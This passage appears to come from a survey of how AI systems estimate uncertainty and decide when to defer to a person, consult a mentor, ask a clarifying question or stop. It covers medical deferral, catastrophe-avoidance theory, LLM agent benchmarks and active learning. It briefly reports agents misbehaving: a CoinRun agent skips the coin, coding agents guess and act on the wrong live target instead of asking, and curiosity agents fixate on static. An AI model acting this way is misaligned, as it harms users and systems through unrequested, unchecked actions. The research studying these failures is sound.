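
Joshi and colleagues suggest that the clinician might consult several colleagues, try an experimental treatment or collect more data when epistemic uncertainty is high. High aleatoric uncertainty means that the patient's course is inherently variable, and only careful treatment can reduce the variation. The clinician can use this distinction to choose what to do next, but the decision to hand over the case depends on the comparison of outcomes.

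They tested the system on a diabetes simulator and on records of 32,960 people with HIV. In place of a clinician, they used other computed treatment policies, such as switching to the second-line drugs that guidelines recommend. Higher outcome scores are better, but scores can't be compared between rows.

| | System alone | "Clinician" alone | With deferral | With deferral, one model only | Decisions handed over |
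|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 40% |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 46% |

The fifth column comes from a version that used a single model of the patient and so ignored epistemic uncertainty. Ignoring it made little difference for diabetes but a large one for HIV. In Joshi and colleagues' diabetes example, epistemic uncertainty made up about 1% of the total variance when the system first handed over. A clinician who saw that figure would conclude that more data would hardly help. However, the calculation holds some of the models' parameters fixed, so it may understate how much remains to be learned. Because no doctors took part, the experiments do not show whether seeing the two figures leads to better treatment.

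### Experts whose reliability drifts

The methods so far assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Suppose that a radiologist's error rate on some type of scan rises similarly, from 17% to 28%, and that the model is wrong on 25% of these scans. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and asking adds 0.05, the expected loss from asking is 0.22 in the early morning and 0.33 in the late morning, compared with 0.25 when the model answers by itself. The system should therefore ask in the early morning and answer by itself in the late morning, even though the data uncertainty and distributional uncertainty about the patient are the same at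 both times.

Mou and colleagues therefore let the deferral rule depend on time. One version learns a separate deferral output for each position in a working session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right the last time the system asked. They compared both with a standard system that ignores time. The experts were simulated, but for CIFAR-10 their accuracy over a session followed that of three real annotators.

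| Task | Measure | Ignores time | One output per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, annotator 454 | Accuracy | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, annotator 1004 | Accuracy | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, annotator 54 | Accuracy | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general group | AUROC | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Hate speech, steadily declining expert | Accuracy | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

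The chest X-ray gain is probably larger than a hospital could expect, because the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to distinguish. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing. When Mou and colleagues replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones, the recurrent network's gains were about the same, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The 0.8-point gain is too small to be sure of with only 200 answers.

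Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback became more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the system receives it only for cases it has handed over. If it stops asking a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest that the system could occasionally defer a case just to check. This may be worthwhile even when the model would probably have done better on that case, because the answer improves later decisions about whether to rely on the expert.

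## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A system that recognises an unfamiliar situation still has to decide what to do. In 2016 AI safety researchers called this a mostly unexplored problem. They imagined a cleaning robot that had learned its job in factories and then moved to an office, where its harsh cleaning materials could do damage and it might try to wash somebody's pet. The robot could ask a person for help, but it may not know what to ask, an emergency may leave no time for an answer, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. Trial and error does not help if a single error causes permanent harm, and in a new situation there is no expert's record from which to learn a deferral rule.

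### A mentor and a limited number of questions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put the problem in mathematical form. At each step $t$, an agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is therefore a product:

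$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Most learning theory adds up the payoffs from each step, so good steps can make up for bad ones. When payoffs are multiplied instead, they can't, and small risks accumulate. A 0.1% risk of failure at each step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. "Regret" is also defined differently here, as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to go to zero as $T$ grows.

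An agent that asks rarely has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization". If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for any two inputs

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Using the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

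### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, there are environments where every agent that asks rarely fails. Plaut and colleagues construct one by cutting the line from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and learning which one gives no information about the other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, where the risk is $L/(2f)$.

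Suppose $L=1$, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions over a million steps. The answers cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the agent has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is never at risk.

The construction works when the number of sections is well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. With fewer sections, the agent could ask about all of them, and with as many sections as steps, the mistakes would be too small to make catastrophe nearly certain. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks a question goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

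### When the mentor is predictable

The mentor in that environment follows no pattern from one section to the next. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic and it saw the right action after every step. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient for this, because it limits the number of mistakes such a learner has to make on any sequence of inputs. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker condition, is enough if the inputs come from distributions that don't concentrate on a few points.

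For example, a mentor might operate on every nodule above a cutoff size that the agent doesn't know. An adversary could keep the agent uncertain forever by choosing sizes ever closer to the cutoff, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If the sizes come from a spread-out distribution, few of them fall near the cutoff, and the agent soon makes few mistakes.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliarity:

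1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the input, and lower the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Choose a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and see what action it proposes.
4. Among the stored answers, find the nearest input for which the mentor took that same action.
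5. If that input is further away than a threshold $\delta$, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The learner limits how often the agent makes mistakes, and the distance test limits how much harm each one can do. If the agent takes a wrong action on an input, the mentor took the same action on another input within $\delta$ of it, so by local generalization the mistake adds at most $L\delta$ to the risk. With $L=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, a hundred mistakes add at most 1%. A smaller $\delta$ makes each mistake less dangerous but requires the agent to ask more often. Plaut and colleagues shrink $\delta$ at a rate that makes both the regret and the fraction of inputs on which the agent asks go to zero.

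Some assumption like local generalization is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes at all, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this while asking rarely, even for a class with finite VC dimension.

### Spending the questions on gambles

The test in step 5 does not account for how noisy the outcomes are. Suppose a system chooses between two drugs for 95 patients and may ask a senior doctor about ten of them. Seventy patients are routine and face no risk. Twenty have a well-known illness for which the better drug causes a fatal reaction in 1% of patients, and neither the system nor the doctor can predict which patients will react. The last five each have a different illness that the system has never seen. For each of these illnesses, one drug is safe and the other kills 40% of patients. The doctor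 knows which drug is safe, but the system can only guess, so each guess carries a 20% risk of death.

If the system asks whenever the outcome is noisy, it uses all ten questions on the well-known illness. The doctor confirms its choice every time, and the system has no questions left when the unfamiliar patients arrive.

| Rule | Questions on the known illness | Questions on new illnesses | Chance that nobody dies |
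|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | $0.99^{20}\times 0.8^5\approx 27\%$ |
| Ask when outcomes are noisy | 10 | 0 | $0.99^{20}\times 0.8^5\approx 27\%$ |
| Ask when the case is unfamiliar | 0 | 5 | $0.99^{20}\approx 82\%$ |
| Doctor decides everything | – | – | $0.99^{20}\approx 82\%$ |

Asking about unfamiliar cases does as well as the doctor with only half the allowed questions, while asking about noisy cases is no better than never asking. A rule based on total risk could do equally well here, because the risk is 20% for the unfamiliar illness and only 1% for the known one. But the system would need to estimate that 20% risk for an illness it has never seen. And if the known illness killed 25% of patients regardless of treatment, the rule would ask about that illness first, even with a perfect estimate of total risk.

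The advice to ignore noise holds only if the doctor has no extra information. If the doctor had a test that revealed who would react badly, and another drug for those patients, the five spare questions would raise the chance that nobody dies from 82% to 86%. The theory excludes this case by assuming the mentor acts only on the input the agent also sees. It also assumes the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, so it doesn't cover when to ask the same question twice.

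### When a mistake changes everything after it

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so a vehicle that had driven into a ditch would be compared with a mentor in the same ditch. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead starts both from the same place, lets each act separately, and compares their total rewards.

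They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing about either action gets only one try and can't tell which is better, but a mentor can show it which one to take.

Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lead to nearly the same distribution over following situations. The proof first converts a learner that gets an answer at every step into one that gets answers at random steps. It then adds the distance test, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that the same agent also earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

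The last stage works because the reward per step is at most 1, so even the worst mistake reduces total reward by at most $T$. If the agent's mistakes add a total risk of 1% over a million steps, they can reduce expected reward by about 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The total risk goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the average loss does too. Outcomes may still be random, but that randomness also affects the mentor's reward, and it never causes the agent to ask for help.

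In $n$ dimensions, the bound on the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help shrinks very slowly, in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes a run 16 times as long in one dimension and about four million times as long in ten. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

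### Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

The agent needs accurate distances, but it doesn't need to know $L$. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the two spots would require different actions, so a suitable measure of distance would have to place them far apart. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

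A video game experiment shows how the measure can fail. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on CoinRun, where the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in testing, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. The researchers then let the agent ask an expert program for its next action.

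Asking for help improved the results, but an agent that asked when its confidence was low mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked only about as well as asking at random, whether the detector used the agent's internal features or the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels.

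To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two further rules on the test levels. Under the rule that used the raw image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Under the rule that used only the agent's internal features, it asked more often when the coin wasn't visible (13.4%) than when it was (6.1%). Trinh and colleagues suspect that the features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no distance computed from those features could show that the coin had moved.

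In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three tasks, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's confidence outperformed a detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten. These results are stronger evidence against that detector than against the theory, because the tasks restart after a failure and so don't reproduce the irreversible harm that makes failing to ask so serious. But they show that asking when a detector flags something unusual is not yet a dependable rule.

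Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid distances altogether. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that some future reward will be $-L$, a very large loss. If it gives a probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, the value it expects is at most

$$1-(L+1)\,q.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of lasting disaster is enough to trigger this. A familiar gamble between rewards of 0 and 1 has an expected value of about 0.5, so noise alone does not trigger a takeover. In a new kind of situation, past rewards no longer rule out disaster, so the expected value drops.

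Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent never causes an event with a short enough description before a mentor has caused it. However, no computer can run the exact algorithm, and the agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones. This caution may also prevent the agent from achieving a beneficial result that no mentor can achieve.

### Mentors who err or answer late

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent with zero regret may do the same. Plaut and colleagues argue that people should perhaps not deploy the system if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

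The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a mentor's mistake in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash.

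The car had stopped in time, found something safe to do while it waited, and asked the right question. Following the answer would add no regret under the theory's definition, which measures regret against the mentor's action. An agent running the 2024 algorithm might repeat the error, because it stores answers and uses them as evidence about similar situations.

The theory also assumes that the mentor replies immediately, and it limits the total number of questions but not how many arrive together. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and they sent so many requests at the same time that a backlog formed and some cars waited long enough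 to add to the congestion.

An unfamiliar event can affect every car in a fleet at once, so a team large enough for an average day may be far too small during one. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

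## Language model agents that can ask, look up or stop

The systems described so far take in an image, a patient's record or a camera view. A language model agent takes in a request, written by someone who may have left something out, and works on it over many steps by searching documents and operating other software. Suppose a hospital secretary tells an agent to book a follow-up scan for Mr Lee. Three things could hold it up:

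- The hospital has two patients called Mr Lee. The request is ambiguous, and only the secretary knows which one she meant.
- The agent doesn't know how long to wait before rescanning a nodule of this size. A guideline gives the interval, so the agent can look it up.
- The interval also depends on whether the nodule has grown, and the agent can't read scans well enough to tell. It should stop or hand that question to a radiologist.

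The ambiguity resembles data uncertainty, because even a perfect model could not tell from the words alone which patient the secretary meant. The uncertainty about the missing rescanning interval is epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends clarification for ambiguity, and retrieval or deferral for missing knowledge. An agent that confuses the two might search the guidelines for the right Mr Lee, although they can't show which patient the secretary meant. Or it might ask the secretary for the interval, which takes up her time and doesn't help if she doesn't know it.

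The boundary is not always sharp. If the appointment system shows that only one Mr Lee is due for a scan, searching it gives strong evidence of which Mr Lee the secretary meant.

The usual entropy formula does little to distinguish the cases, because an agent normally runs on a single trained model. As noted in the survey, the mutual information is zero with only one model, so the formula classifies all the uncertainty as noise, even when the model lacks a fact. An agent that relied on the formula would mistake its ignorance of the guideline for ambiguity in the request.

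### Which remedy models choose

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether language models can match the remedy to the problem. Their benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases drawn from five collections of general questions, expert questions, technical support queries and software tasks. They sorted the cases mainly by what it took for a model to get the answer right:

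- **Missing documents (250 cases).** The model succeeded with the right documents but failed after the researchers removed some of them.
- **Ambiguity (250 cases).** The model failed on a vague question but succeeded once it received a clarification.
- **Limited ability (150 cases).** The model failed even though the documents contained the answer.

Each model then had to choose whether to search for more documents, ask the user (played by GPT-4o) or reason step by step. The researchers treat step-by-step reasoning as the remedy for limited ability, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model stops or hands the task over when it should.

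| Model | Right remedy overall | Missing documents recognised | Ambiguity recognised | Limited ability recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 12% | 85% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Llama-3-70B | 41% | 12% | 97% | 2% |

(The recognition rates for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B imply an overall accuracy of about 41%, so they may come from a different run.)

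The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right remedy in 55% of cases. Always asking the user would have been right in 38%, and the weaker models did little better than that. They mostly identified the wording of the question as the problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user clearly asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the accompanying document is about classes in London. A model might ask whether the user meant London when it should have looked for better documents.

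Choosing the right remedy more often did not always lead to better answers. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly less often than GPT-4o (46% against 49%), but its answers scored slightly higher after it carried out its choice (0.69 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even after a correct diagnosis, a badly worded question to the user or a poor search can lead to a poor answer.

Liu and colleagues also found a better way to diagnose the problem. The model first writes down the question it needs answered. If that question only rephrases the original, the model probably lacks ability. Otherwise, the researchers supply a made-up answer and ask the model for a different one. For "Which city do you mean?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", which suggests that only the user can answer. For a factual question, a model that lacks the answer tends to repeat the one it was given, which suggests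 that it should search. Using this test when simpler judgements disagreed raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61%, and the average over six models from 47% to 56%.

### Which question to ask

Once an agent has decided that the user holds the missing information, it still has to choose a question. Let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $h$ everything the agent has seen so far, and $A_q$ the user's unknown answer to question $q$. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a rule that it credits to Deng and colleagues, which is to choose the question with the largest expected information gain about the user's intent:

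$$q^\star=\arg\max_q I(\theta;A_q\mid h).$$

The agent asks this question only if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking. The gain is the mutual information used as the BALD score, with the user's intent in place of the model's parameters. It is zero for asking the secretary about the guideline, since her answer would reveal nothing about what she wants.

The information gain is measured in bits, though, while the burden of asking is measured in time or annoyance. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the secretary means the older Mr Lee, and has no idea whether she would prefer a morning or an afternoon appointment. The loss is 10 for booking the wrong patient, 0.5 for booking the wrong half of the day, and 0.3 for each question.

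| Question | Information gain about intent | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Which Mr Lee? | 0.47 bits | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Morning or afternoon? | 1 bit | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| What interval does the guideline give? | 0 bits | 0 |

An agent that chooses questions by information gain alone should ask about the time of day, but one that minimizes expected loss should ask the secretary only which patient is meant. The survey acknowledges that only uncertainty relevant to the decision matters, and with that restriction the rule becomes one based on the value of information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* partly does this by rewarding agents during training for questions that both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make the agent's later use of software more reliable.

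### Whether agents ask when they should

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asks the model at each step to score its confidence in the action it is about to take and how incompletely the user has specified the goal. If the second score is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask for clarification. A single confidence score can't support this rule, because it may be low either when a clear task is difficult or when the request is vague.

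Matsnev tested the method with five language models on simulated online shopping and household tasks. Half of the requests had details removed, such as a product's colour or the object to be moved. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Method | Shopping | Household tasks |
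|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two separate scores | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is calculated from the share of requests that are incomplete, which is half, and is not one of Matsnev's methods. Using two scores was clearly better than using one, but on average it did no better than always asking. Results varied widely around that average. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked a question on only 48% of incomplete requests, but 94% of its questions were necessary. On shopping tasks, it asked on about 10% of incomplete requests, and only 27% of its questions were necessary.

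The extra instructions may also distract the model. Across all of Matsnev's benchmarks, agents completed 28.6% of tasks with one confidence score and 27.0% with two. Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and little on the task. With DeepSeek-v3.2, success on the modified household tasks fell from 54% to 23%.

These tests show whether an agent notices a vague request, but not whether it confuses vagueness with a lack of knowledge. The removed details were all things the user would know. The simulated user also revealed the full request no matter how poorly the agent worded its question.

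Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to detect incomplete instructions and another to write the code. They tested this system on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, with important details removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and nearly matched agents that had complete instructions. It also asked questions less often on simple problems.

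Real software work is harder to test this way, partly because models may remember the solutions to well-known problems and so not need to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, avoided SWE-bench Verified for that reason. They took 300 database and programming tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each. An agent could not look up or plausibly guess this information, but it could ask a simulated colleague, who gave useful answers only to questions about it. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts.

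| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

One unresolved gap is enough to make a task fail, so these figures fall more steeply than the quality of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar share of relevant questions but resolved only 14% of the gaps because it rarely asked. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36%.

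In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had only the written description, compared with 61% when it also had access to the databases. A phrase such as "quick pit stops" may look clear until the agent searches the data and finds no definition of "quick". An agent may therefore need to look things up before it can see what to ask.

Failure to recognise ambiguity seems to explain only part of the poor results. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Claude models asked most often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied instructions to place a piece that the model could confuse with others. GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the study to assess whether it asked about the right instructions.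 Models asked more often when their beliefs were more spread out, but that spread only weakly predicted when they would choose the wrong piece.

Failing to ask is most serious when the agent can do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on incomplete instructions for managing live computer systems. When the agents acted on the wrong target, it was often because it was unclear which target the user meant. Information about how much damage a mistake could cause only weakly affected their behaviour, although any sensible comparison of losses would favour asking more as the possible damage grows.

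Better methods help, but results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *CONTRA* (2026) found that Edwards and Schuster's approach often missed necessary questions on a different set of programming tasks. Its own method generates many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change the program. This method had the highest F1 score with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for asking relevant questions and resolving gaps. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, even in the domain it had not trained on, so poor judgement about asking comes at least partly from how developers train models. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, which may ask more sensibly.

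### Equal risk, different actions

An agent can also get into trouble halfway through a task, when asking the user is no longer enough. A common safeguard estimates the chance that the agent will fail and brings in a person or a stronger model when that chance passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to measure. The estimate describes what will happen if the agent continues, but the decision depends on how much stepping in would improve the outcome. If $U$ is the final utility after all costs, the "intervention advantage" of action $i$ after history $h$ is

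$$A_i(h)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid i,h]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h].$$

Suppose the booking agent has an 82% chance of failing in each of two cases. In case A, it has misread a complicated set of scheduling rules but hasn't changed anything yet. A stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. In case B, the agent has cancelled the patient's slot, and another clinic has taken it. There is an 18% chance that that clinic will give it back, whoever asks. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and handing the task over subtracts 0.05.

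| Action | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 | 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 |
| Hand over to the stronger model | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.05 = −0.69 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of handing over | 1.39 | −0.05 |

The agent should hand over in case A and stop in case B, for a total utility of 0.75. A rule that uses only the 82% risk estimate has to treat both cases alike, and the best such rule hands over both, for a total of 0.06. A more accurate risk estimate would not help, because 82% is already correct in both cases.

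The source of the uncertainty matters here because the risk in case A comes from the agent's limited ability and the risk in case B comes from chance. As in the rule for deferring to an expert, the source matters only to the extent that it affects what the stronger model could change. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that thresholding the risk is still optimal when the only alternative to continuing is to abstain for a fixed payoff, which is the situation Chow's rule describes.

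Zhang and colleagues measured how much utility is lost when an agent's predicted risk of failure is used to decide whether it should hand over a task. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each run of an agent to the same point several times and let it continue, stop or hand over to an expert program, so they knew the result of every option. They then trained one predictor on whether the agent would fail and another on the utility of handing over, keeping everything else the same. The average utility lost, compared with the best available action, was 0.51 with the first predictor and 0.09 with the second. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best action in 46% of situations and stopping was best in 48%.

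Recalibration cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence scores from 0.463 to 0.006. It did not change the agent's decisions because the scores kept the same order, so the utility lost stayed at 0.318.

A further test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. The controller that compared actions handed over less often than the one that used failure risk, and its agents succeeded more often.

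| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Act on failure risk | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Stop at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |
| Compare the actions | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |

The best policy was only slightly better than giving up at once, because the researchers set the penalty for a failure equal to the reward for a success. They also cannot say how much of the gain came from handing over the right tasks and how much from stopping the hopeless ones. Comparing the actions gained little on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was for the same model to check its own answer. The method also needs training data on actions the agent didn't take, which developers can get by rerunning a simulated kitchen but not from a hospital, where a patient's treatment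 can't be replayed.

Stepping in can even make things worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, tried a range of risk thresholds for interrupting a small model as it answered questions that require several facts. Without interruptions, it got 57% right. The best threshold gave 54%, and the others gave between 43% and 52%. An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. If 60% of the interrupted runs would have failed, and interrupting rescues 20% of those but derails 40% of the rest, the success rate among interrupted runs changes by

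$$0.6\times0.2-0.4\times0.4=-0.04.$$

When the helper is usually better and rarely does harm, a simple uncertainty score may be good enough. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) propose *ReDAct*, in which a small model suggests each action and a large model takes over for that step if the small model gave its suggestion a low probability. Deferring step by step can prevent an early mistake that the agent could not undo later. On ALFWorld, the small model Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of tasks alone and GPT-5.2 completed 78.3%. Together they completed 80.8%, with the large model making about 15% of the decisions.

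Piatrashyn and colleagues also tried calling GPT-5.2 at random steps, aiming for the same number of calls, and this system completed 77.0% of tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a better model take some of the steps. Choosing those steps by uncertainty added 3.8 percentage points, which is not much more than the statistical error in the comparison.

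## Choosing which data to collect

Suppose a hospital wants to retrain its classifier and can afford to label only 500 of the 10,000 unlabelled scans in its archive. Uncertainty sampling, a common selection rule, picks the scans on which the classifier is least confident. It would pick the scans with borderline nodules first, because the classifier gives each of them a probability of 0.5.

But one more label would barely change the classifier's estimate for these nodules. So, on the standard argument, the hospital should choose scans by their epistemic uncertainty and ignore the rest of their total uncertainty.

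### When the noisiest examples look the most useful

Uncertainty sampling can fail badly when some labels are random. In *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022) arranged artificial data points in four crescent moons, one for each class, and gave the points in one moon random labels. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the points the classifier is least confident about, selected almost exclusively from the random moon. The classifier learned a poor boundary between the other classes and got 53.7% of the test points right, compared with 84.7% for a method designed to avoid noise.

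The researchers then tested the methods on photographs of house numbers, adding noisy images to make up 80% of the pool. The noisy images were plain black with random labels, plain colours with labels drawn from three options per colour, or photographs of a single digit with random labels. Each method started with 2,000 labels and requested 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. The table shows the final accuracy.

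| Selection rule | No noise | Black images | Coloured images | One digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.1% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 53.9% |
| Least confident | 77.8% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| Mutual information (BALD) | 78.8% | 84.7% | 69.1% | 43.1% |
| Diversity (Coreset) | 80.7% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 65.5% |
| Loss and hidden-state difference (LHD) | 78.5% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 66.0% |

Without noise, the rule for choosing images hardly mattered. When one digit had random labels, choosing the least confident images was 24 percentage points worse than choosing at random. Choosing by mutual information, which is supposed to ignore noise, was still 11 points worse than random. Using epistemic uncertainty to choose data depends on estimating it well, and here the estimate was apparently too poor.

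The diversity rule picks images unlike those already chosen, without estimating uncertainty. It chooses few of the noisy images because they all look similar, and it might do worse if they were as varied as the clean ones. LHD, which Khosla and colleagues designed, compares the network with a running average of its own earlier versions and selects images on which the two continue to differ. These are the difficult but learnable images, since on randomly labelled ones the two soon converge on the same poor prediction.

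### Agents that watch static

Agents that explore by trial and error can make the same mistake. Rewards may be rare in a maze, for instance, so developers often add a "curiosity" reward for observations that the agent predicted badly. If one room has a television showing static, the agent can never learn to predict the picture, so it keeps earning the reward and may stay and watch. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

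Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for learning progress instead. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ be the logarithm of the current model's squared prediction error, and let $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$ be the same quantity as expected from the model before its last update. The reward is
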